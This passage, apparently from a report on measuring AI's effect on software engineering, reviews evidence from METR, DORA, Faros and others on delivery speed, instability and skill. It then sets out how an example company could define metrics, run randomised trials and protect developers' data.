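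Another approach is to measure whether Anthropic's models are improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this with access to internal data. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

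Progress depends on computing power and on experiments that take a fixed time to run, as well as on how fast people work, so a doubled pace of progress doesn't show how much faster each person works. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would take about ten times the uplift it was seeing, or roughly 40x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and gives a guess of about 5x, provided this means that people do all their work five times faster. Depending on which estimate is closer, the same doubling could reflect a moderate gain for each researcher or an enormous one.

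## Do faster tasks lead to faster and more reliable delivery?

Like Anthropic's research, software delivery includes steps that don't get shorter when people work faster. Even if an agent halves the time it takes to code a feature, the feature still has to wait for decisions, review, testing and release. AI may leave these steps as slow as before, or slow them down by creating more work that has to go through them.

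### Amdahl's formula

In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that can use them. The same reasoning applies to delivery:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Here *p* is the share of delivery time that AI affects, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose coding takes up 30% of the time from planning a feature to releasing it, and AI makes coding twice as fast. The overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.15) = 1.18, so delivery takes 15% less time. If the clinic's rescheduling page used to take 20 working days, 6 of them for coding, greater speedups would have these effects:

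| Speedup of coding | Days of coding | Days until release | Reduction in delivery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 | – |
| 2 | 3 | 17 | 15% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 15.2 | 24% |
| 100 | 0.06 | 14.06 | 30% |

Beyond a certain point, applying AI to other steps is more useful than making coding even faster. If AI doubled the speed of steps that take up 60% of delivery time, for example by also helping with tests and requirements, delivery would take 30% less time, the same reduction as if coding were instant.

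The share *p* is measured in calendar time, including waiting, not in a developer's working hours. The formula also assumes that the other 14 days stay the same. If the page waits three more days for review, the gain from coding twice as fast disappears.

### How a review queue grows

Suppose the reviewers at a software company can handle ten changes a day on average. In the simplest model of a queue, changes arrive at random, review times vary randomly, and the whole team works like one reviewer:

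average days until review is finished = 1 ÷ (changes reviewers can handle per day − changes submitted per day)

| Changes submitted per day | Share of time reviewers are busy | Average days until review is finished |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 |
| 9.8 | 98% | 5 |

Going from 9 to 9.8 changes a day is an increase of only 9%, but it makes the average time five times as long. Reviewers clear backlogs during quiet hours, and those who are almost always busy have few of them, so the backlog from one hectic morning can last for days. At ten or more changes a day, the backlog keeps growing.

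Larger changes have a similar effect because they take longer to read. If each review takes 20% longer, the team can handle only 8.3 changes a day. At eight changes a day, the average time per change then rises from half a day to three days.

Reviewers don't usually let a queue grow forever. They may work longer hours, read less carefully or approve changes without reading them, so review times can stay short even as quality falls. The queue grows only if developers use the time they save to submit more or larger changes.

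A company can let some changes skip human review. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that the company has merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance pull requests over several years, most of them without human review. These make routine changes, such as updating the libraries a program depends on. New features are harder to approve automatically. Spotify's monthly merged changes have since more than doubled with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and the company has changed its testing, monitoring and ability to undo faulty releases. If the risk per change stayed the same, doubling the number of changes would double the number of failures.

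Few teams may be getting the full benefit. daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* summarises data from CircleCI, which sells build and test automation, on more than 28 million automated runs. Average throughput rose by 59% in a year, but most of the increase came from the top 5% of teams. The median team's activity on feature branches, where developers prepare changes before merging them, rose by 15%.

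### DORA's surveys of 2024 and 2025

In its 2024 survey, DORA, a research programme at Google, asked roughly 3,000 professionals about their use of AI and their software delivery. For every 25% increase in AI adoption, it estimated 1.5% lower throughput (how quickly and often teams release changes) and 7.2% higher instability (how often those changes fail or need unplanned rework). The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) responded to these results by suggesting that the industry was speeding up a step that was not the main constraint on delivery.

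DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 professionals in June and July 2025, when coding agents were only beginning to spread. Higher AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, reversing the previous year's result, but it was still associated with higher instability. It was also associated with better self-assessed effectiveness and code quality, and had no clear relationship with burnout.

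We don't know how much the effects changed between the two years. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, said in TechTarget's *Google DORA* that the two surveys measured them differently. The 2025 results are in standard deviations, which express differences between people relative to the usual spread of answers. Harvey called the improvement real but not huge.

All of these results are associations in survey answers. DORA compared people with similar traits, workplaces and processes but different levels of AI adoption, and did not assign AI to anyone at random. It nevertheless writes in its summary that AI "improves" throughput. The adoption score makes that conclusion doubtful, because it combines how much people rely on AI, how often they turn to it and how much they trust its output. A team whose tests catch mistakes quickly can release often and also has good reason to trust AI-written code, so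 good delivery could cause higher adoption. The link between adoption and instability is harder to explain this way, since people whose releases keep failing would presumably trust AI less.

DORA found no sign that AI adoption weakened the link between instability and bad outcomes. Instability still went with poorer products and more burnout, although some people argue that it matters less when a team can repair faults quickly. DORA acknowledged that its survey could not explain why throughput had improved while instability hadn't. Harvey thinks teams are under constant pressure to move faster and deal with stability afterwards.

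### The early dip in productivity

DORA offers another explanation in DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), released in April. It expects most organisations to go through a J-curve, in which productivity first falls and later rises above its old level. It gives three causes for the dip:

- Learning curve: developers spend time learning the tools and changing how they work.
- Verification tax: they have to check AI-written code, and there is more code to check.
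- Pipeline adaptation: testing and approval have to expand to handle more changes.

DORA treats higher instability as part of this temporary phase. That is a forecast, since two annual surveys both found higher instability and can't show that it will pass. A manager could also explain any disappointing result as the bottom of the curve, so it makes sense to decide in advance when productivity should have recovered.

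The accompanying calculator has an example in which 500 staff, who cost $176,000 each per year, lose 15% of their productivity for three months. This dip costs $3.3 million. The figures are assumptions, and DORA calls the actual depth and length of the dip unpredictable. The rest of the example works as follows:

| First-year item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tools, training and infrastructure | −$5.1 million |
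| Early dip in productivity | −$3.3 million |
| Developers' time saved | +$11.0 million |
| Revenue from extra features | +$1.0 million |
| Extra downtime from failed releases | −$0.3 million |

The net gain is about $3.3 million, a 39% return on the $8.4 million investment. Nearly all of the return comes from saved time, which the calculator values at full salary. If that time were worth half as much, for example because developers spent it on less important features, the gain would become a loss of about 27%. DORA says the estimate is highly uncertain and is meant to start a discussion.

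DORA has not published an annual report for 2026. In September, *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reported that DORA had announced it would not run a survey or publish an annual report this year, and would rely more on interviews and observation. DORA's latest survey results therefore date from mid-2025, before most of the growth in coding agents. Circei, who runs the engineering analytics vendor Waydev, warns that the remaining comparisons will come mostly from vendors like his own.

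### Faros's records of developers' work

Faros, another analytics vendor, uses telemetry from task trackers, code editors, version control and incident records. In its July 2025 analysis of over 10,000 developers, Faros found that developers completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests with AI, but company-level delivery measures stayed flat. These figures come from Faros, which repeats them in its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, although some web pages attribute them to DORA.

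Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) updates the analysis with about two years of data, up to March 2026, from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Developers used tools including GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, some of them in agent mode, but agents opened fewer than 1% of pull requests on their own.

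| Change from low to high AI use | 2025 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per developer | +21% | +34% |
| Merged pull requests per developer | +98% | +16% |
| Large features ("epics") per developer | not measured | +66% |
| Size of pull requests | +154% | +51% |
| Median time in review | +91% | +441% |
| Bugs per developer | +9% | +54% |
| Incidents per pull request | not measured | +243% |

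The two columns don't show a trend. Faros says that the analyses cover different companies and periods, and that readers should compare only the direction of the effects. Even so, it describes the change from a 9% increase in bugs per developer to a 54% increase as an acceleration.

Of these measures, large features come closest to useful output, and a 66% increase would be a considerable gain. But like story points, large features have no fixed size, and a team may divide its plans into smaller pieces once work moves faster. The delivery data also suggest a slowdown, with deployments per week down 11 to 12% and the time from commit to release up 480%. Only about 10% of the dataset includes these two measures, and Faros advises caution with the 480% figure because teams varied so much.

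Developers can finish more tasks by working on several at once, even though each takes longer. For example, a developer might work on one task at a time, take two days for each, and finish five in ten days. With agents, the same developer might keep four tasks going, take five days for each, and finish eight in ten days. Output rises by 60%, but anyone waiting for a particular task waits two and a half times as long.

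Faros's analysis has no comparison group of teams whose AI use stayed the same. Most teams probably used AI least at the start of the two years and most at the end, so any reorganisation, growth or change in products during that time could affect the results. Faros also reported only measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use and data from at least six companies, so readers can't see which measures AI use did not seem to affect.

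The most alarming figure, Faros's reported more-than-tripling of the probability of an incident per merged pull request, is hard to reconcile with the 58% rise in monthly incidents. If both figures described the same teams taken together, the number of pull requests would have had to fall by more than half, yet merges per developer rose. The figures may come from different teams, or Faros may have averaged each team's percentage change, so that a team going from one incident to five counts as +400%. The bug figures are much more consistent. With 16% more pull requests, 54% more bugs per developer means about 33% more per pull request, close to the 29% that Faros reports.

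### Where the survey and the telemetry agree

| | DORA, 2025 | Faros, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Nearly 5,000 survey responses | Records of 22,000 developers' work |
| Period | June and July 2025 | About two years to March 2026 |
| Comparison | People with higher and lower AI adoption | The same teams at low and high AI use |
| Speed | Higher throughput | More merged changes, but fewer deployments where measured |
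| Failures | Higher instability | More bugs and incidents |
| Main weakness | People who adopt AI may differ in other ways | Other things changed over the two years |

Faros argues that surveys record how developers feel, while telemetry records what happens. This is partly right, since developers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed. But DORA also asks about events, such as how often deployments fail, and people who were too optimistic about AI would probably report fewer failures, not more. Telemetry also has gaps, since it covers only companies that use Faros's product and can't show whether anyone needed the extra features.

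DORA and Faros both found more failures where AI use was higher. Because they made different comparisons with different weaknesses, the two results together are more convincing evidence of a link than either alone, but they don't establish that AI caused the failures. The evidence for faster delivery is weaker because the two sources partly disagree.

DORA and Faros also disagree about whether good engineering practices help. DORA says AI amplifies an organisation's strengths and weaknesses. In its Adidas example, teams that could test and release independently gained 20 to 30% in commits, pull requests and speed of feature delivery, while teams that depended on a central business system gained little or nothing. Faros found that quality fell just as much in companies with strong practices. Both could be right if good practices increase the gain in speed but don't prevent the extra failures.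 However, in Honeycomb's *AI Amplifies Your Existing Practices*, a software company reports 2.5 times its earlier throughput without lower quality standards, though this is the company's own account.

### What could be making releases less stable?

More frequent releases can't directly explain DORA's survey result, because both of its instability measures are shares of deployments, which stay the same if a team doubles both its releases and its failures. Releasing more often can still increase the number of failures. In the example for DORA's calculator, a company goes from 50 releases a year to 56, and its failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. Failures then increase by 34%, from 2.5 to about 3.4 a year, but the extra releases alone would increase them by only 12%.

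Larger changes are a more plausible explanation for the increase in bugs and incidents. In Faros's data, pull requests grew by 51% while bugs per pull request rose by 29%. If these averages describe similar teams, the number of bugs per changed line fell by about 15%. The code may then be no worse than before, and each pull request may just contain more of it. Faros has not yet tested whether the increase remains after adjusting for size.

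Larger releases are also more likely to fail. Suppose every change has a 1% chance of causing a failure. A release with five changes will fail about 5% of the time, and one with ten changes nearly 10% of the time. A team that merges more code but releases less often, as some of Faros's customers seem to do, could double its change fail rate without writing worse code.

Reviewers may also be catching fewer faults. Faros reports that 31% more pull requests were merged without any review. How much this matters depends on how many changes went unreviewed before. A rise from 10% to 13% of all changes, for example, would be small. Reviewers who approve code after a quick look could be a bigger problem, but those changes are recorded as reviewed.

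Faros itself blames the quality of the code that AI writes. To separate this from the other explanations, a company needs to trace each failure to the change that caused it and calculate failures per merged change, grouped by size and by the kind of review. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| More releases | More failures in total, but the same number per merged change |
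| Larger changes | More failures per change overall, but not among changes of the same size |
| Larger releases | More failures per release, but the same number per merged change |
| Weaker review | More failures per change of the same size, mainly where review was brief or missing |
| Worse code | More failures even among changes of the same size with equally careful review |

These invented figures show why the grouping matters:

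| | Small changes | Failures | Large changes | Failures | Failures per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 800 | 8 (1%) | 200 | 10 (5%) | 1.8 |
| With AI | 500 | 5 (1%) | 500 | 25 (5%) | 3.0 |

The overall failure rate rises by two-thirds, although neither small nor large changes have become riskier. This company should limit the size of changes before it hires more reviewers.

The effect of human review is the hardest to isolate because the changes that skip it tend to be the safest ones, as with Meta's RADAR. A fair comparison requires people to review a random sample of the changes that would otherwise skip review. Failures among low-risk changes are rare, so the sample may have to include thousands of them.

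## How can an organisation define and monitor its own measures?

A company can trace a failed release to a large or poorly reviewed change only if it has recorded the size and review of every change, so it has to decide early what to record. Noda warns that teams too often pick metrics before working out what they want to know. A safer approach is to start with a decision the company has to make and collect the few figures that could change it.

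Suppose the company that builds the clinic's booking system has 36 developers and four analysts, in four teams of ten. Nearly all of them already use AI, and the company has three decisions to make:

- **Completion:** Developers use a small completion model that runs on their own computers. A larger model in the cloud may be better, but it would send customers' code to an outside provider. Management would accept this only if tasks took about 20% less time.
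- **Elicitation:** The analysts use an LLM to prepare interviews, suggest follow-up questions and write up the answers. Should they continue?
- **Review:** Should an AI reviewer comment on every pull request before a colleague reads it?

### From a decision to a metric

The company can go through the same steps for each decision:

1. Write down the decision, who will make it and when.
2. State the goal behind it and the questions that would show whether the company has reached it.
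3. Choose a metric for each question and define the unit of work.
4. Pair every speed metric with a guardrail metric.
5. Record a baseline.
6. Choose a comparison and calculate how many tasks it needs.
7. Agree on the result that would change the decision before anyone sees the data.
8. Review the results on fixed dates and drop metrics that no longer inform a decision.

Steps 2 and 3 follow the goal-question-metric method, which Victor Basili and colleagues developed in the 1980s, originally to study defects in NASA software. A goal states what the organisation is examining, which property of it matters, for what purpose and from whose point of view. People then write questions about the goal before looking for metrics.

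Google uses a variant called goals, signals, metrics. A signal is something that would be true if the organisation had reached its goal, whether or not anyone can measure it. For the review decision, the two methods together might produce this:

| Level | Review at the example company |
|---|---|
| Goal | Authors get approval sooner, and no more faults reach customers |
| Questions | How long does a finished change wait for approval? How many faults do reviewers miss? |
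| Signals | Authors stop starting another task while they wait; the clinic reports no more faults than before |
| Metrics | Median working hours until a person approves; share of merged changes that need a repair within 60 days |

Neither metric measures how often authors start another task while they wait. The company might have missed this gap without the row for signals. It could ask developers about this twice a year or leave it unmeasured.

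### Definitions and baseline

A metric's definition should be precise enough that two people would calculate the same figure from it. Wittig and colleagues point out, for example, that studies measure both the time until someone approves a pull request and the time until someone merges it, which may be later. The example company measures the time until a person approves the change, and counts only working hours so that a change submitted on Friday evening doesn't appear to wait for 60 hours.

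The unit for measuring completion is a task that a developer expects to take one to eight hours. The developer records a time estimate before a model is assigned to the task, then reports the minutes worked when the change is ready to merge.

The company then records eight weeks of ordinary work as a baseline. It must wait another 60 days to learn how many of the last changes in that period needed a repair. The baseline describes work with the company's current AI tools, not work without AI. A dated list of new model versions, price changes and staff changes will help explain later shifts in the figures.

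### The scorecard

| Work | Metric | Data source | Owner | Review interval | Result that would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion: speed | Working minutes per task | One question to the developer before the merge | A senior developer | End of trial | Significantly less time with the cloud model: switch to it |
| Completion: guardrail | Faults per task that tests or reviewers find before the merge | Test logs and review comments | Head of testing | Monthly | A rise of a quarter: keep the local model |
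| Elicitation: speed | Analyst minutes per interview, including preparation, writing up and checking | Analysts' time records | Senior analyst | Quarterly | No saving: stop using the LLM |
| Elicitation: guardrail | Share of development hours spent on missed or misunderstood requirements | Cause recorded for each late change | Product manager | Every six months | A rise of half: use the LLM only for writing up |
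| Review: speed | Median working hours from "ready" until a person approves | Pull request records | One team lead | Monthly | No fall after three months: switch the AI reviewer off |
| Review: guardrail | Share of merged changes that need a repair or reversal within 60 days | Version control and fault reports | Head of testing | Quarterly | A rise of half: switch the AI reviewer off |
| All three: cost | Cost of working time plus model fees, per task | Time records and invoices | Finance manager | Quarterly | Higher than the baseline: use a cheaper model or fewer licences |

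The metric's owner checks the data and reports the result. In JetBrains' *The State of Developer Experience and Developer Productivity*, 56% of respondents said team leads were responsible for such measurements. Giving team leads this job is practical in a small company, but nobody should own the metric for a tool they chose.

### Three ways to compare

| Design | Suitable for | What it can establish | If few people will work without AI |
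|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of tasks | Completion, interviews | The effect on the people doing the tasks | It can still compare two AI tools or settings |
| Staggered rollout by team | Review | The effect on a whole team, including reviewers | It can still measure what a new tool adds to the existing ones |
| Before-and-after comparison | Rework, costs | That something changed, but not why | It compares the old set of tools with the new one |

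Tasks are the natural unit to randomise in the completion trial. *What's DAT?* (Beller, Park and colleagues, 2025), an account of how Meta measures development time, distinguishes between changes that developers hardly notice, such as a larger model, and obvious ones, such as a new editor interface. A company can switch the model from one task to the next, but switching a developer back and forth between interfaces makes little sense. The example company can toss a coin to assign each task to the local or the cloud model, so nobody has to give up AI. The analysts can toss a coin for each interview.

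A trial of AI against no AI would be harder to run. The developers who volunteer may be those who gain least from AI, as METR suspected of its own trial, and some may use AI when assigned to work without it. In two pilot studies for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% and about 25% of participants in the groups without AI used it anyway. If developers use AI on 30% of the tasks meant to be done without it, a true reduction of 20% would be measured as 14%, and the trial would need about twice as many tasks to detect it.

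An organisation can also avoid the problem by randomising the code instead of the people. To test whether a stricter version of a testing tool saved time, Meta converted a random half of the places in its code that could be converted automatically, then compared about 10,000 changes. Developers spent 14% less time on changes that touched only converted files. The comparison group may also have included code that Meta could not convert automatically, which used the tool in unusual ways and might take longer to change anyway. The example company could test instruction files for agents in the same way, by adding them to a random half of its repositories.

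An organisation can also use a standard task, but this takes a lot of preparation. *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (Paradis, Murillo and colleagues, 2025) describes the preparation for Google's trial of AI features. The team randomised developers because anyone who repeated a task would have learned from the first attempt, and designing two equally difficult tasks was not feasible. They needed eight pilot sessions to develop a task that people could reliably finish in 90 minutes.

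The AI reviewer affects authors and their colleagues, so the example company should introduce it team by team. It draws lots for the order, starts one team each month and compares the teams that have the reviewer with those still waiting. Every team eventually gets the tool, which makes the design easier to accept than a permanent control group. However, the results are imprecise. If a fifth of the variation in results is between teams, 36 developers in four teams provide about as much information as 14 independent ones. Four teams can also be ordered in only 24 ways, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The company might detect a large change in review time but should not expect to detect a moderate one.

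A before-and-after comparison takes little effort, but other events can easily distort its results. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) studied Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI from January 5, 2026. The analysis stops before Microsoft told most engineers to give up Claude Code, because engineers forced to switch would have looked like voluntary adopters of Copilot CLI. Microsoft's staff had also had access to other forms of Copilot for years, so the results show what command-line agents added to existing AI tools.

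### How many tasks are enough?

For a trial that randomises tasks, the number needed depends on how much task times vary:

tasks per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ ÷ ln(1 − *f*))²

Here *f* is the fall in task time that the company wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of task time. The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size if it is real. A σ of 1.0 is plausible for mixed programming work. With that σ and a typical task time of two hours, about two-thirds of tasks take between 44 minutes and five and a half hours.

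For a 20% fall, ln(0.8) is −0.223, so the trial needs about 315 tasks in each group. Forecasts reduce this number because they explain part of the variation in advance. If forecasts and actual times have a correlation of *r* on the logarithmic scale, the remaining deviation is σ × √(1 − *r*²). A correlation of 0.8 would cut the deviation from 1.0 to 0.6. The correlation in METR's first trial was around 0.6, which would cut it only to 0.8.

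| Remaining standard deviation | 10% fall | 20% fall | 40% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1,414 | 315 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 905 | 202 | 39 |
| 0.6 | 509 | 113 | 22 |

If each of the 36 developers finishes three suitable tasks a week, the company gets 108 a week. With a deviation of 0.8, it can finish the completion trial in just under four weeks. A trial with 12 volunteers would take 11 weeks, and a firm with five developers would need about half a year, by which time the tools would probably have changed.

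Guardrail metrics need even more data because faults are rare. Suppose 5% of changes normally need a repair within 60 days. To detect a rise to 7.5%, the company would need about 1,470 changes in each group, or 27 weeks of work. A four-week trial can therefore show that a model saves time, but it is too short to show whether the model causes more faults. If the company switches to the cloud model, it should keep monitoring the repair rate for at least six months.

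The analysts hold about six interviews a week, which gives 36 in each group after 12 weeks. Even if interview times vary much less than programming times, with a deviation of 0.5, that is only enough to detect a saving of about 28% or more.

Small teams can measure large effects. A five-person team could detect a 40% fall with about 80 tasks, in five or six weeks. For smaller effects, it can rely on published trials of similar work and use its own records mainly to look for harm. A non-significant result does not prove that a tool is useless. If a developer's time costs $90 an hour, a $30 monthly licence pays for itself by saving 20 minutes a month, which is too small a saving for a trial of this size to detect.

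### What companies record

Orosz and Tacho's *How tech companies measure the impact of AI on software development* describes what 18 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Dropbox, recorded in 2025. Almost all tracked both a measure of speed, such as merged pull requests, and the share of changes that failed. Three-quarters asked developers how satisfied they were with the AI tools. Few still considered acceptance rate important, and costs were not widely measured.

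Tacho is the chief technology officer of DX, which sells tools for collecting this kind of data, and Orosz invests in DX. Almost all of the 18 companies were DX users. The article is therefore better evidence of what companies with mature measurement programmes do than of what companies usually do.

Some companies use unusual metrics. Glassdoor counts the product experiments it runs each month, on the theory that AI should make it easier to try out ideas. Microsoft counts "bad developer days", on which obstacles and tedious tasks get in the way of coding. According to DX's *How 18 companies measure AI’s impact in engineering*, engineers at Dropbox who regularly used AI merged 20% more pull requests and had fewer failed changes. These engineers had chosen to use AI, so the comparison doesn't show how much AI contributed.

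By May 2026, Dropbox no longer considered the number of pull requests a sufficient measure. *Beyond code generation* (Okumura, 2026) describes a four-stage model: whether people use the tools, how their workflows change, whether AI contributes to production work, and whether customers get value sooner. Dropbox also tracks guardrails such as the share of changes that pass their tests on the first run. Okumura gives no figures for the last stage, which matters most and is the hardest to measure.

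DX's own framework has three categories:

| Category | Examples of metrics | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | Weekly users, AI-written share, tasks given to agents | Shows use, not benefit |
| Impact | Hours saved per week, satisfaction, merged pull requests, change fail percentage, "human-equivalent hours" of agents' work | Hours saved are self-reported, and human-equivalent hours give full credit for work nobody would have done by hand |
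| Cost | AI spending, net time gain per developer, agent hourly rate | Leaves out the time people spend checking |

The example company could take the headings from this framework, but it would still have to choose its metrics based on the decisions they need to inform. Tracking everything in the table would take a lot of work and let people pick whichever figure they liked.

### Meta's diff authoring time

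Meta has built a way to measure working time automatically. A "diff" is its name for a pull request, and diff authoring time (DAT) is the active time that people spend on one. The system works as follows:

1. Software on the developer's computer records which program is in use and leaves out periods without keyboard or mouse activity.
2. When the developer commits a change, the system assigns the preceding work session to that commit.
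3. Version control shows which commits belong to which diff, so the system can add up the sessions.
4. A further rule adds a few minutes of work in other coding tools immediately before a matched session.

DAT counts each minute towards at most one diff, so a person's total can't exceed the hours in a day. Beller and colleagues compared DAT with screen recordings of about 20 diffs and found it more than 90% accurate on average. They asked developers how long they had worked on 968 diffs, immediately after each one shipped. Their answers were generally close to DAT but slightly higher. A small company can therefore get useful data by asking developers this one question, without building a monitoring system.

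Meta reports winsorised means, which are averages calculated after capping the most extreme values. For example, if 99% of tasks take less than 20 hours, a task of 60 hours counts as 20. This prevents one forgotten timer from distorting the month's average. A median would also prevent this, but it can miss real improvements. According to Noda, when LinkedIn cut some very slow builds from 25 seconds to 3, the median build time hardly changed.

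DAT counts human activity, so an agent running in the background doesn't add to it. This avoids one of the problems in METR's second trial. But DAT leaves out work that never becomes a diff. If a developer spends an hour on an agent's failed attempt, throws it away and writes the change by hand in 40 minutes, DAT may record only the 40 minutes. The example company should therefore use its form to collect all the time spent on the task, including abandoned attempts.

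### Model fees and checking time

The cost of a task consists of everyone's working time and the model fees, including fees for failed attempts. These invented figures compare a change written by hand with one written by an agent:

| | By hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Author writes code or instructions | 150 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Author checks and repairs | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Colleague reviews | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
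| Working time at $90 an hour | $270 | $180 |
| Model fees | – | $15 |
| Total | $270 | $195 |

Writing takes 73% less time, but the total cost falls by only 28%. Checking, repair and review cost $120 with the agent, eight times the model's fees. A company that switched to a cheaper model could easily lose more through extra checking than it saved in fees. The agent would stop saving money if its fees reached $90 per task.

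DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) defines an agent's hourly rate as human-equivalent hours divided by AI spending, which gives hours per dollar rather than dollars per hour. Dividing spending by hours instead gives $15 ÷ 3 hours, or $5 an hour, in this example. Including the human working time raises the rate to $65 an hour. DX also defines net time gain as time savings minus AI spending, so a company has to convert hours to dollars, or dollars to hours, before subtracting.

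Fees can change quickly. Among DX's customers, median AI spending per organisation rose from about $1,500 in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly $44,000 in the second quarter of 2026. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that token costs influenced which code developers accepted, which model they chose and what they delegated. A new spending limit can therefore change the results of a trial even if the model stays the same.

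### Effects on skill

An LLM can save developers time now but leave them less able to find faults later. Shen and Tamkin's randomised trial is the most direct evidence on how AI affects professional developers' learning. Fifty-two people, mostly professional or freelance developers, had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

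The group with AI scored about 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI scored about 65%. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the latter's score as 67%. The gap was largest for questions about debugging. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The seven participants who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, while the four who let the AI write all the code averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, those who asked about concepts may have been more interested in learning.

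Developers may also understand less of the code they produce with LLMs. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment in which 35 students, academics and developers wrote one small Java program by hand and another with a chat model, Qwen3-32B. The researchers then planted four faults in each program and asked the participants to find them without AI.

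| | Written by hand | Written with the LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Average programming time | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s |
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% |
| Average time spent looking for faults | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s |

With the LLM, participants spent ten minutes less on programming, but they spent half a minute longer searching for faults and missed more of them. A single missed fault in the clinic's system could take up more than the ten minutes saved. The programs were very small, and several participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with the size of the task.

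The evidence on longer-term effects is limited and mixed. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 41% of students who had used AI could not recall any line of their own code at the second of two tests, compared with 4% of those who had not. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites a 211-person trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores, and most of the gain remained a week later. None of these experiments followed developers for months.

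Surveys can't settle the question either. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of practitioners reported significant learning benefits from AI, and the same percentage named skill degradation as a problem.

The example company can adapt Oertel's method. Twice a year, each developer spends an hour without AI looking for planted faults in code that they merged the month before. The exercises should be similarly difficult each time so that the results can be compared. If the share of faults found falls from one round to the next, the company could have developers write some changes by hand, or explain an agent's code to a colleague before merging it.

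### Individual or team data?

Organisations have good reasons to collect data on individuals. Trials are more precise when they compare tasks done by the same developer. Individual records also show who benefits. Webflow, for example, found that AI saved the most time for developers who had been at the company for more than three years. A team average could hide one person who struggles with the tools and needs training.

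The case against reporting individual figures to managers is stronger. A monthly ranking would mostly reflect chance. If a developer of exactly average speed finishes 12 tasks a month, with a deviation of 0.8 after allowing for the forecasts, their typical time in any one month could easily appear 36% shorter or 57% longer than average. Individual figures also leave out the help developers give colleagues, and they can be gamed, as Amazon employees quickly did with a ranking of AI use. In JetBrains' survey, 66% of developers were not confident that the metrics used to measure their productivity truly represented their work.

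Meta collects DAT for each person but bars its use in performance reviews. In Aviator's *The Science Behind DAT, Meta’s Productivity Metric* (2025), Beller says that developers know exactly what the system records and how Meta uses the data.

The example company can do something similar by having one person analyse the data under coded names, letting developers see their own figures, and showing managers only group results. Because each team has only one analyst, a team-level figure for elicitation would identify that person, so the company should report elicitation only for all four analysts together. A manager who wants to know who needs help can ask the team, which will usually be quicker than waiting for enough data.

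### When to retire a metric

The company should drop a metric when no plausible result would change a decision. This can happen because the decision is final, people have learned to game the metric, or the tools have changed. The share of code written by AI may soon be an example, because it stops distinguishing between teams as it nears 100%. Among DX's customers, it rose from 24% in the last quarter of 2025 to 52% in the second quarter of 2026.

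If the company's developers hand most of their tasks to agents, the choice of completion model will matter little, and the company can drop both completion rows from the scorecard. Working minutes per task would still be useful for measuring the effect of agents as long as developers can say which task they were working on. Once developers supervise several agents at a time, the company may have to measure total working hours per finished feature instead.

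The company should track the old and new metrics side by side for at least one quarter, so that it can tell a change in the work from a change in how it measures the work. It can keep the guardrails for repairs and missed requirements much longer, because losing a patient's booked appointment is a failure whichever tool wrote the code.
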